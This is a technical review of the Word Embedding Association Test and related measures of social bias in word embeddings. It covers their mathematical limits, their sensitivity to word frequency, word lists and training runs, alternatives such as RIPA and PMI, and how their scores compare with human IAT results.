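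The difference between the WEAT score and Cohen's *d* matters for the original ten tests because many of their effects were close to the WEAT score's limit. The flower and insect test (1.50) and the career and family test (1.81) have similar scores, but these convert to Cohen's *d* values of about 2.3 and more than 4.

### The same limit in the IAT

For one pair of blocks, the IAT's D score has the same formula as the WEAT effect size, with trials in place of words, so the proof above also applies. The full D score averages two of these scores, so it also lies between −2 and 2, the range that Cummins and Hussey give.

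The limit of 2 holds only when the two pairings have equal numbers of trials. Greenwald and colleagues' test of preferences between George W. Bush and Al Gore had 20 trials in block 3 and 40 in block 6, which raises the limit for that pair of blocks to 2.12.

*Implications of the Implicit Association Test D-Transformation for Psychological Assessment* (2015) points out that without random noise in the latencies, this formula would give everyone an extreme score. Someone who took exactly 600 milliseconds on every trial of one pairing and exactly 601 on every trial of the other would get a D of 2, even though the difference is trivial.

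A WEAT has the same property if the words within each set have nearly equal scores. The comparison is inexact because much of the variation in a person's latencies comes from lapses of attention and other accidents, while *tulip* and *daisy* may really have different associations in the text.

### More stereotyped words, lower effect sizes

Because V is in the denominator, strengthening an association can reduce the effect size. Suppose the score for *tulip* rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the other three words' scores stay the same. The gap between the sets grows from 0.12 to 0.22, but d falls from 1.90 to 1.58 because the flowers' scores now differ much more from each other.

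Schröder and colleagues found this pattern in DistilBERT, a compact language model that produces contextual embeddings. They scored job titles stereotypically held by men or by women against male and female words. In a larger selection of titles, the scores of the two groups slightly overlapped. A smaller selection separated the groups more clearly but gave a lower effect size. They conclude that the WEAT can confirm that a stereotype is present but measures its strength poorly. They add that large differences in effect size can still be informative. In another model, the two groups of titles had similar scores and the effect size was low.

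*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, gives a more dramatic example that is probably a mistake. It reports an effect size of 1.73 in the language model BERT for *footballer* and *bishop* against *hairdresser* and *sociologist*. Substituting more strongly stereotyped jobs, such as *nurse* for *sociologist*, gave effect sizes of −0.09 and almost exactly zero.

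These low figures are impossible if the words scored as described. If every word in X scores higher than every word in Y, d is positive, and with two words in each set it is at least 1. The original 1.73 is the highest value possible for lists of this length when d is calculated with the sample standard deviation, so stronger stereotypes could not have raised it.

### Shared leanings and false zeros

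Adding the same amount to every target word's score changes neither the gap nor the spread. Raising each score in the original example by 0.20 gives 0.30, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.14, and the effect size is still 1.90. If these were the scores of *engineer*, *mechanic*, *nurse* and *librarian* against male and female words, all four jobs would be closer to the male words. The WEAT would detect the difference between the two pairs of jobs, but not that both pairs are closer to the male words.

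Schröder and colleagues (2021) use "skew" for a leaning shared by a whole set of words and "stereotype" for differences in leaning between words. They prove that the WEAT effect size is not sensitive to skew. This matters if a company wants to know whether an embedding associates work in general with men, but it matters less in a comparison like the IAT's, which tests whether people or texts connect men with science more than with the arts.

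The effect size can also be zero when the words within each set differ in their associations. Suppose the two words in X score 0.10 and 0, and so do the two words in Y. The sets have equal means, so d is 0, but one word in each set is still closer to A than to B. If a researcher puts those two words in X and the other two in Y, d becomes 2, although no vector has changed.

Schröder and colleagues therefore say that the effect size is not "unbiased-trustworthy". They use this term only for measures that give the no-bias value only if every target word is equally close to all the attribute sets. The association score of a single word meets this requirement, because it is zero exactly when the word's average similarities to A and B are equal.

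Their standard is so strict that almost every set of words would count as biased, because hardly any word in a real embedding has exactly equal similarities to two lists. A score of zero does correctly show that X and Y don't differ on average. But it is a mistake to treat that score as evidence that an embedding has no bias, for example after a researcher has tried to remove gender associations from it.

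If all the target words have the same score, d is undefined, because both the gap and the standard deviation are zero. This would happen in an embedding whose target words were all perfectly neutral. If the scores differed by tiny random amounts, d would be defined and could take any value between its limits.

### Word frequency and vector length

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argue in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that the WEAT "systematically overestimates bias". Part of their argument concerns cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

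Ethayarajh and colleagues define bias in terms of the training text. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that the dot products of skip-gram with negative sampling approximate the entries of a table of how often words occur together, though skip-gram never builds that table. Each entry is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, minus a constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased between two attribute words a and b if its entry with a equals its entry with b. For skip-gram, this means that w is as likely to occur near a given use of a as near a given use of b.

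Under ideal training, an unbiased word has equal dot products with the vectors of a and b. Suppose both dot products are 3, and the vectors of w, a and b have lengths 3, 5 and 6. The cosines are then

cos(w, a) = 3 / (3 × 5) = 0.200

cos(w, b) = 3 / (3 × 6) = 0.167

The word gets an association score of 0.033, although it is unbiased by Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition. Earlier studies had found that the square of a word vector's length rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that an unbiased word gets a score of zero only if the words a and b are equally common in the training text.

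Target words can have non-zero association scores and still produce an effect size of zero. If every target word had the same offset of 0.033, the offset would cancel when the WEAT subtracts one target set's mean score from the other's. For unbiased words to produce an effect, the target sets must also differ in how closely they relate to both attribute words.

Suppose all four target vectors have length 3. One word in X has a dot product of 3.3 with every attribute word, and the other has a dot product of 2.7. For the two words in Y, the dot products are 1.8 and 1.2. All four words are unbiased, but their association scores are 0.037, 0.030, 0.020 and 0.013, which gives an effect size of 1.86.

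The same difference in length can also hide an association. If a word's dot product is 3 with a and 3.6 with b, it is more strongly associated with b by Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition. But its cosine with each is 0.200, so its association score is zero. The WEAT can therefore overstate or understate bias as they define it.

### What depends on ideal training

Equal dot products with vectors of unequal length always give unequal cosines, however an embedding was trained. But treating equal dot products as the absence of bias requires assuming that training makes the embedding reproduce the table of word associations exactly, and that every word's context vector is the same multiple of its main vector. Neither assumption is exactly true of a real embedding, which has to compress a very large table into a few hundred numbers per word. The link between vector length and word frequency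 is also only approximate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' own measurements show that the first assumption can fail badly for the words that matter most. On their scale of gender association, where negative numbers indicate an association with women, *nurse* scored −0.190 in the training text but −1.047 in the embedding.

There is also a case for ignoring length. Schröder and colleagues (2021) point out that Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition concerns the training text, and that it is unclear how far information in a vector's length affects fairness when the vectors are used. Some programs, such as those that group similar documents, may compare vectors directly by cosine, so a difference in cosine can affect their output even if it comes from word frequency.

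Longer attribute lists reduce the frequency problem but do not remove it. In a list of eight or 25 words, a few unusually long or short vectors have less influence on the average. But if most of the pleasant words are more common than most of the unpleasant ones, adding more words of the same kind will not correct the imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that gender tests often avoid the problem because their words come in pairs of similar frequency, such as *man* and *woman*. Pleasant and unpleasant words do not pair up this way. Adding target words doesn't help either, because the same attribute vectors affect every target word.

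### Doors and curtains

The other part of Ethayarajh and colleagues' argument does not depend on assumptions about training. With only one word in each target set, V is zero, so d is always 2 or −2 unless the two words have equal scores. They illustrate this with words that should have no gender.

| Target words (X, Y) | Attribute words (A, B) | Test statistic | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *door*, *curtain* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.021 | 2 | 0 |
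| *door*, *curtain* | *girlish*, *boyish* | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 |
| *door*, *curtain* | *woman*, *man* | 0.071 | 2 | 0 |
| *dog*, *cat* | *womanly*, *manly* | 0.001 | 2 | 0 |

*Door* scores as more male than *curtain* when the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but as more female when they are *man* and *woman*. In the last row, a cosine difference of one thousandth produces the maximum effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that a researcher can get almost any desired result, with high statistical significance, by choosing the attribute words.

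The association does reverse, but its statistical significance is an artifact. Two words can be ordered in only two ways, so the original formula can only give a p-value of 0 or 0.5. If ties count, as in May and colleagues' version, the zeros become 0.5 and none of the results is significant. The *girlish* and *boyish* result, which Ethayarajh and colleagues label "inconclusive", agrees in direction with the *masculine* and *feminine* result. Its p-value is 0.5 only because the test is one-sided and the attribute words are in the opposite order.

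Little of this applies to the published WEATs. With eight or 25 words in each set, the target scores vary within the sets, so d can take any value up to its limit, and the permutation test has thousands of regroupings to compare. A researcher could still choose attribute words to favour a result, but most of the words in a list would have to favour it. The point about scale still applies, because a tiny gap can produce a large effect size.

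The two arguments show that the WEAT can indicate an association between unbiased words, and that tests with one word per set are useless for judging an association's strength. They do not establish that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. That would require evidence that the errors usually go in one direction in tests of normal length.

### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement ("inner product" is another name for the dot product). It gives a separate score to each target word. With one pair of attribute words, the calculation is

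RIPA(w) = w · (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

Let *rose* be (3, 1), *peace* (4, 2) and *filth* (2, 4). Subtracting *filth* from *peace* gives (2, −2), which has a length of 2.83. The dot product of *rose* with this difference is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, so the RIPA of *rose* is 4 / 2.83, or 1.41. In the frequency example, w had a dot product of 3 with both attribute words, so its RIPA is zero whatever their lengths.

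When there are several word pairs, such as *man* and *woman* or *king* and *queen*, the researcher first finds the direction that best captures the differences between the paired vectors (their first principal component). RIPA then measures how far each target word's vector extends along this direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues used such a direction in 2016 to reduce gender bias, by subtracting from each vector the part that lies along it.

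With ideal skip-gram training, the RIPA for a single pair is proportional to log [p(w | a) / p(w | b)], which compares how likely w is to occur near each attribute word. A researcher can therefore estimate what the score would be if the embedding matched its training text exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues made this comparison for an embedding trained on Wikipedia. The table shows the average strength of gender association, ignoring its direction.

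| Type of word | Number of words | In the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as *queen* | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as *nurse* | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral, such as *ballpark* | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training strengthened the association for gendered and stereotyped words but not, on average, for neutral ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to shared contexts. In their account, *king* and *man* appear near similar words, which brings their vectors closer together than their direct co-occurrence would. They had to estimate two constants to calculate the figures for the text, but a wrong estimate would change all three groups in much the same way, so it could not easily explain why the association grew in only two.

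Unlike the WEAT, RIPA requires attribute words that form meaningful pairs, which suits gender but not the lists of pleasant and unpleasant words in six of the ten original tests. It also has no fixed range. A word's RIPA can be as large as the length of its vector, and doubling the vector of *rose* doubles its score. So although RIPA removes the influence of the attribute words' frequencies, the target word's own frequency can still affect the result.

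RIPA has no significance test either. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because an association based on few co-occurrences is more likely to be accidental, and the vectors do not contain the co-occurrence counts. They criticise the WEAT's p-value for ignoring this uncertainty. A consistent difference across 25 words still gives some protection against errors in individual vectors, but not against errors that affect a whole set, such as a set of rare names.

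They also argue that RIPA depends little on which pairs define the direction, provided that the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. This condition failed when Schröder and colleagues computed a gender direction from 25 word pairs in BERT. Two unusual pairs largely determined the direction, which had little in common with the other pairs. Leaving those two out gave a direction that represented the remaining pairs better. RIPA was not designed for embeddings like BERT's, but it would be worth checking for such unusual pairs before using RIPA on any embedding.

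### Adjusting the vectors instead

Ono and colleagues keep the cosine but change the vectors to address anisotropy. Anisotropic vectors crowd towards certain directions, so even unrelated words have high cosines. The average cosine was 0.997 in a sample of vectors from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 0.192 in a small version of GloVe.

Crowding raises cosines, but it changes the WEAT effect size only if it affects some words more than others. If it raises every cosine by the same amount, the increase cancels when the association score subtracts the mean cosine with B from the mean cosine with A. If it shrinks all the differences by the same factor, d stays the same, as in the example with scores ten times smaller.

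To correct for this, Ono and colleagues use a procedure called whitening. They estimate the average vector and the spread in each direction from 100,000 samples of text. They then subtract the average from every word's vector and rescale each direction so that all have the same spread.

When the ten original WEAT tests were repeated on seven models with whitened vectors, over 30% of the 70 results changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse, and effect sizes moved in both directions. In the most anisotropic models, whitening also brought cosines closer to standard benchmarks of similarity in meaning. This is a good reason to prefer whitened vectors for measuring similarity in those models, but it is weaker evidence that the new WEAT results are correct, because the benchmarks do not test social associations.

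## What happens when the word lists, word frequencies or training runs change

Researchers test how stable WEAT results are by changing one input, such as the training run, the word lists or how common the words are, and measuring how much the score changes. Averaging several results reduces random variation, which can go in either direction, but does not remove a consistent error, which pushes every result the same way.

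### Repeated training runs

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, compared repeated runs of word2vec, GloVe and fastText, which is related to word2vec but also uses the fragments of spelling inside each word. Even after 30 passes through the text, on average less than 60% of a word's nearest neighbours stayed the same between runs for word2vec and GloVe, compared with around 90% for fastText.

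WEAT scores varied less than this might suggest. Borah and colleagues trained each method three times on a Wikipedia sample of about 46 million words, then ran eight of the original tests. The table gives the lowest and highest effect sizes for six of these tests.

| Test | fastText | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.15 to 1.17 | 1.25 to 1.37 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | 1.64 to 1.65 | 1.45 to 1.49 | 1.62 to 1.68 |
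| European American, African American names | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.39 to 0.40 | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| Mathematics, arts | 0.84 to 0.86 | 1.10 to 1.16 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Mental, physical disease | −0.94 to −0.93 | 1.34 to 1.43 | 1.20 to 1.40 |
| Young, old people's names | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.87 to 1.16 | −0.04 to 0.06 |

The largest gap between runs of the same method was 0.29. Three runs are too few to show the full range of scores a method can give, but the differences between methods are much larger. In the disease test, fastText gave almost the same score in all three runs, and that score had the opposite sign from the other two methods' scores. More runs would make each method's average more precise but wouldn't bring the averages closer together.

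The racial associations were also much weaker than the 1.41 that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found with Common Crawl. Borah and colleagues attribute such differences to their smaller collection of text. They also removed very common words before training, using a standard list that includes *he* and *she*, so the mathematics test probably ran without some of its attribute words.

### Vector size and training method

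The length of the vectors is another choice that has little to do with what the text contains. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained word2vec and fastText on English Wikipedia at seven sizes, from 20 to 1,000 numbers per word. With word2vec, the effect size on the career and family test hardly changed across the sizes (mean 1.85, standard deviation 0.04), but it varied much more on the flower and insect test (mean 1.12, standard deviation 0.55).

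Rai and Awekar trained only one embedding of each size, so these figures include some variation between runs. Borah's word2vec runs differed so little on the same test that this variation is probably not the main cause of the standard deviation of 0.55. In six of the eight word2vec tests, the effect shrank as the vectors got longer, but with seven sizes, only two of those correlations are stronger than chance would easily produce. The fastText tests showed no common trend. Rai and Awekar conclude that vector size affects different associations differently.

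Their fastText results also conflict with those of Borah and colleagues. The mean effect size in the mathematics and arts test was −0.19, whereas the earlier runs gave about 0.85. Both studies used Wikipedia, but the amount of text and the way it was prepared differed, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

The researchers who extended the WEAT to other languages also found large differences between embedding models. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports that their results changed much less when they replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors.

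### Borrowing reliability statistics from psychology

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, applied three kinds of reliability from psychology to embeddings. They trained skip-gram and GloVe on two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history, and on a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained each combination of method and text 32 times, with different random starting points. They then scored words against 23 gender pairs, such as *he* and *she*, using three rules: the WEAT's association score with one word on each side, RIPA, and a count of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male rather than female.

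| Kind of reliability | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest | The random starting point | Acceptable for most words and pairs |
| Agreement between raters | The scoring rule | Low for most words and pairs |
| Internal consistency | The words in a list, or the gender pairs | Acceptable for most lists and for the 23 pairs together |

The researchers measured test–retest reliability with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences they wanted to detect with the variation between runs. A value of 1 means the runs agree perfectly, and most words scored above 0.6. Rare words scored lower, but few scored badly. In one set of results, about one word in 1,000 from the full vocabulary fell below 0.5, compared with one in 10,000 among common words.

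Here, differences in score between the 23 gender pairs count as signal. A word has high test–retest reliability if, for instance, it scores as more male with *he* and *she* than with *uncle* and *aunt* in every run. Reliability can therefore be high when the pairs disagree strongly, and it even depends on their giving different scores.

Agreement between the scoring rules, measured by intraclass correlation, was low, even though their scores for target words were highly correlated (0.84 to 0.92). The intraclass correlation for a word measures whether the rules agree about which gender pairs give it higher or lower scores, and rules can disagree about that while ranking words in much the same order.

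Du and colleagues measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of an average over several items. They tested six of the WEAT's lists, including *career*, *family* and *science*, and most reached the usual standard of 0.7. The mathematics list was consistent in the science forum but much less so in the history forum, so a list that is consistent in one collection of text may not be in another.

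They also investigated why some words are more reliable than others. The training method accounted for 18% of the variation in test–retest reliability and 43% of the variation in agreement between rules, while the choice of text accounted for only 1% and 3%. They used each method's default settings, so these results do not show which method is better. They did not examine validity.

### Changing the gender pair

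In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions against ten gender pairs, one pair at a time. They used a single embedding, the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, so they did not measure variation between training runs.

They then treated each pair as a rater labeling every profession male or female, and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.45 for the WEAT's association score and 0.42 for RIPA. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same direction with all ten pairs. The changes in score were often large, although a tiny shift is enough to reverse the direction of a word near zero. On average, 69% of switches from one pair to another moved a profession's association score by more than one standard deviation of the scores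 in the whole vocabulary.

Small changes in the form of a word also changed the results. With the pair *she*–*he*, *surgeon* was classed as male and *surgeons* as female. Agreement between *she*–*he* and *She*–*He* had a kappa of 0.65, but agreement between *gal*–*guy* and *Gal*–*Guy* had a kappa of only 0.03. *Guy* is also a man's first name, so the capitalised pair may have quite different associations.

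The choice of word pair affected the results more than the choice between RIPA and the association score. With the same pair, the two formulas agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.83. But RIPA depended more on the pair than Ethayarajh and colleagues had claimed. They had given *man*–*woman* and *king*–*queen* as an example of similar pairs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the first pair with the second, 91 of the 320 professions changed direction.

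They also tested words they expected to be associated with one gender. For 26 animal names, such as *lioness* and *rooster*, the association score agreed with the correct sex at an average kappa of 0.42. For 58 words based on a 1974 inventory of traits considered desirable in men or women, the average kappa was 0.17. The second result is weaker evidence against the measure than the first, because recent news articles may not contain the stereotypes of 1974.

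These experiments test the association score more severely than a full WEAT would. If a gender pair shifts every word towards the female side, many male animals get the wrong label and kappa falls, but the shift cancels in a WEAT effect size. The WEAT's gender tests also average over eight words on each side, which reduces the influence of an odd pair like *gal* and *guy*.

This averaging helps reconcile Zhang's results with the good internal consistency that Du and colleagues found. Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items. If the scores from all 23 gender pairs have the same spread, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation between two pairs is only 0.09. Individual pairs can therefore disagree a great deal while the average over all of them is fairly dependable. A list of eight words would need an average correlation of 0.23 to reach the same alpha.

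### Where the word lists come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed lists from the social sciences. The reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear, and for one paper Antoniak and Mimno could not find the complete lists.

Some word lists contained the associations they were supposed to help detect. A list for domestic work included *mom*, so domestic work would appear female partly because of how the researchers defined it. A list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*, which could raise the ugliness score of any group that people describe as overweight or old.

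To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained skip-gram embeddings on New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles and two sets of Goodreads book reviews, repeating the training on 20 random resamples of each collection. They then took six lists labelled as female from different papers and measured how close each was to the average vector of the WEAT's unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels but differed widely in reviews of history and biography, so a researcher asking which genre portrays women more negatively could reach different conclusions with different lists.

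However, not all of those lists are meant to represent the same thing. One consists of jobs and roles that people stereotypically associate with women, such as *nanny*, *baker* and *socialite*. Replacing *woman* and *girl* with these words changes what the test measures as well as the words it uses, so the experiment probably overstates how much results would vary between equivalent lists.

Antoniak and Mimno also found that word order can matter for methods that find a direction from paired words, such as RIPA with several pairs. It does not affect the WEAT, which averages over each list. With the usual gender pairs, one direction accounted for much of the variation among the differences between paired words. After they shuffled the words, so that *she* might be paired with *father*, no single direction dominated. For words about wealth and poverty, shuffling unexpectedly produced a stronger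 direction than obvious pairs like *richest* and *poorest*. For lists of Chinese and Hispanic surnames, shuffling made no significant difference.

Lists that resemble each other are harder to separate. Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial lists, each with a random word and its four nearest neighbours, and measured how well one direction captured the differences between two lists. Scores tended to be lower when the lists were more similar, with a correlation of −0.67. In an extreme case from the published lists, the surnames representing Black and White Americans both included *Harris* and *Robinson*, and the two lists had a separation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

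van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, tried to reproduce these results. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own and asked Antoniak for missing details by email. They confirmed most of the findings, including the wide differences between female lists. Similarity affected separation in all four collections, but it had the reported effect on the strength of the direction only in the New York Times and Wikipedia collections. In the book reviews, that effect was absent or slightly reversed. They also could not match the original vocabulary sizes, which may explain some smaller differences.

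### When one list does most of the work

Two attribute lists of equal length can contribute unequally to a score, for example when the cosines with list A vary a lot and those with list B hardly vary.

| Target word | Mean cosine with A | Mean cosine with B | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

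The scores follow the target words' cosines with list A almost exactly. If A contained European names and B African names, a researcher might describe the result as a contrast between the two groups, although nearly all the differences between the target words would come from their closeness to the European names. Reporting the average cosine with each list separately would reveal this without new data, but more training runs would not.

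### Shuffling Wikipedia

Word frequency can affect cosine similarity through vector length, as Ethayarajh and colleagues showed mathematically. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this effect in practice in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They gave each word an association score based on the WEAT's eight female and eight male words, then compared words of different frequencies. In GloVe vectors pretrained on Wikipedia and news, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned strongly male on average, while less common words leaned female.

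Common words might really occur in more male contexts. To test this, Valentini and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe on a copy of English Wikipedia with about 1.7 billion words, and then on five copies whose words they had shuffled. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its context. In a shuffled copy, *nurse* should appear near *she* no more often than chance predicts, so a measure of association should show no association between them.

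GloVe and skip-gram both still found male bias, which increased with word frequency and was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. Rare words leaned female on average with GloVe and slightly male with skip-gram. The scores were averages over the five shuffled copies, so the error is consistent and not due to one random order.

Valentini and colleagues think the scores reflect a difference in frequency between the male and female words. In their copy of Wikipedia, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times. This imbalance is a kind of bias, but a researcher can measure it by counting. An association score is instead supposed to measure the contexts in which men and women appear.

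Word frequency can shift a word's association score. In a WEAT, this shift cancels if the two target sets are equally common. If mathematics words are more common than arts words, they may score as more male even in shuffled text. The WEFAT gives each occupation its own score, so it has no second target set to cancel the shift. Its correlation with the share of women in each occupation would be too high if job titles for male-dominated occupations tended to be more common.

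### Counting words instead

Valentini and colleagues compared these results with a measure that needs no vectors, which they had proposed in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021). It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a word x and a list of words A,

PMI(x, A) = log [ P(x, A) / (P(x) P(A)) ]

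Here P(x, A) is the probability that x occurs within a few words of any word in A. The bias score subtracts the PMI with list B:

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

The word's own frequency, P(x), appears in both terms and cancels, leaving how much more likely x is to occur near words in A than near words in B.

Suppose *nurse* accounts for 300 of every million words near female words and 100 of every million near male words. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is 1.10. This means that *nurse* is three times as common near female words as near male words, whereas a difference in cosine has no such plain meaning.

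The score is also close to the logarithm of an odds ratio, a standard statistic with a known margin of error. Suppose the ratio of 3 came from a text in which *nurse* occurred 300 times near female words and 300 times near male words, but there were three times as many words in total near the male words. The ratio's 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.6 to 3.5. With only three occurrences of *nurse* on each side, it would run from about 0.6 to 15. A researcher can therefore tell when a result rests on too little text, which can't be determined from a cosine or the WEAT's permutation test.

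On the shuffled copies, the PMI score did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* also reports that the score did about as well as GloVe and skip-gram in Caliskan and colleagues' comparisons of gender with occupations and first names.

PMI counts only direct co-occurrence, so it misses the indirect links that bring synonyms together in an embedding. A researcher may therefore have to list many related words to capture an association. PMI also cannot show what an embedding has learned from those links, so it suits questions about a text better than questions about a system that uses the embedding. Its scores are noisy for rare words, which is a problem for lists of first names.

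### Making *he* rarer

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues left the text in order and changed the frequency of one attribute word. They deleted random sentences containing *he* until about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 uses remained, while the frequency of *she* hardly changed. Because the deletions were random, the remaining uses of *he* should have occurred in much the same contexts as before. They then scored each of 4,384 words by its cosine with *she* minus its cosine with *he*.

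The scores changed substantially, and differently for each training method. With fastText, every frequency group shifted towards the female side as *he* became rarer. With skip-gram, mainly the most common words shifted this way. GloVe's scores changed most, because common words moved towards the more common pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*.

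The same happened with *african* and *european*, and with *rich* and *poor*, so the problem is not specific to gender. The most extreme version makes *he* more than a thousand times rarer than in the original text and uses only one attribute word on each side. An ordinary WEAT would usually have a smaller imbalance and longer lists. Still, the experiment shows that frequency alone can reverse the order of words, which matters when comparing texts from different periods or genres in which the words are not equally common.

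### Possible remedies

Valentini and colleagues tried 78 combinations of training settings on shuffled text, and cosine similarity depended on word frequency in all of them. Using Euclidean distance instead did not solve the frequency problem either.

Matching the words for frequency is more promising but difficult, even for the gender pairs that Ethayarajh and colleagues considered well matched. In Wikipedia, *boy* occurs 124,000 times and *girl* 142,000, but *his* occurs 9.6 million times and *hers* fewer than 6,000. In the full WEAT lists, the male words occur three times as often as the female words. Removing the pronouns reduces that ratio to about 1.4. Valentini and colleagues did not test these shorter lists, and dropping the pronouns would also remove the words that worked best in some of Zhang's experiments.

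Longer lists may not help much. Kozlowski and colleagues found only small improvements from adding word pairs, according to Antoniak and Mimno. In Du's experiments, singular pairs such as *boy* and *girl* gave more repeatable scores than plural ones, and Zhang and colleagues found neutral opposites such as *she* and *he* the most robust. These choices mainly reduce variation between words and training runs, and do not correct an error that all the words share.

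Antoniak and Mimno recommend documenting where each list came from and comparing its results with those of alternative lists. Results can be compared across training methods in the same way. Scores on the instruments and weapons test were positive with all three of Borah's methods, ranging from 1.45 to 1.68. Scores on the disease test ranged from −0.94 to 1.43, which gives no reason to prefer the positive result.

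## How WEAT scores compare with human responses and social data

*Science* published the WEAT paper in 2017 with a commentary by Anthony Greenwald, who saw three possible reasons for the agreement between the tests. People might learn their biases from language. For instance, children who often hear women mentioned alongside families might come to associate the two. People's biases might instead shape what they write. Or something else, such as the division of paid work and childcare, might influence both. To help separate these explanations, Greenwald suggested tracking language and implicit bias over time to see which changes first.

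The ten original tests can't be used to choose between the three explanations, because all three predict that WEAT scores will match human responses. Later researchers compared text with people across many topics, countries, cities, readerships and decades. These comparisons give a better estimate of how well text predicts human responses, and they let researchers rule out some rival explanations. Good prediction alone does not show whether text influences people or the reverse.

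### Ratings of single words

Embedding scores match human responses most closely when people rate the words directly. Durrheim and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Austin Kozlowski and colleagues in which online workers rated the gender, race and class associations of 54 words, such as *boxing*, *nanny* and *salad*. The ratings correlated with the words' positions in a Google News embedding at 0.88 for gender, 0.70 for race and 0.52 for class. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) used 4,671 English words that people had rated from very feminine to very masculine. Those ratings correlated at 0.63 with scores from film and television subtitles and at 0.59 with scores from Wikipedia.

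These results are good evidence that vectors contain information about gender that English speakers recognise. But someone who rates *nanny* as feminine is reporting how people use the word or who does the job, and may not think only women should do it. The ratings therefore validate the WEAT more as a measure of shared associations than of attitudes.

### Predicting IAT results across topics

Researchers had found a close match between text and the IAT before the WEAT existed. In 2012 Dermot Lynott and three colleagues used counts of how often words occur together to predict the results of 16 IATs on topics such as race, obesity and drug use. The correlation with people's D scores was 0.79, according to Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019), in *Are You What You Read?*

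A much larger comparison, Bhatia and Walasek's *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (2023), found a weaker match. It used about 200,000 responses to 95 IATs from Project Implicit. The topics included dogs and cats, gay and straight people, the Red Sox and Yankees, and astrology and science. For each topic, Bhatia and Walasek averaged the D scores and tried to predict the average from word2vec vectors trained on news.

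They calculated WEAT scores without the final division by the standard deviation, because dividing obscured the differences between topics. They also tried a second method, the valence estimation model (valence means pleasantness or unpleasantness). It uses an existing set of 13,915 words that people had rated from 1 to 9 for pleasantness. A regression finds weights for the 300 numbers in a word's vector so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the word's rating. The model then estimates ratings for the two things in an IAT, such as astrology and science, and subtracts one estimate from the other.

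| Method | Variation between topics explained | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT with the IAT's own pleasant and unpleasant words | 13% | 0.36 |
| WEAT with all the rated words, split into a pleasant and an unpleasant half | 20% | 0.45 |
| Valence estimation model | 26% | 0.51 |

The model performs better partly because it learned from people's ratings as well as from text. Its performance still shows that the vectors contain information about pleasantness that the original WEAT misses. A modest correlation between WEAT scores and IAT results can therefore come partly from WEAT's crude formula, as well as from a difference between text and people.

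Bhatia and Walasek found that, across the four IATs about pleasantness that Caliskan and colleagues had reproduced, WEAT scores correlated at 0.26 with the sizes of the human effects, compared with 0.58 for the valence model. Neither figure is strong evidence on its own, because a correlation based on four points must reach 0.95 to be significant at the usual level.

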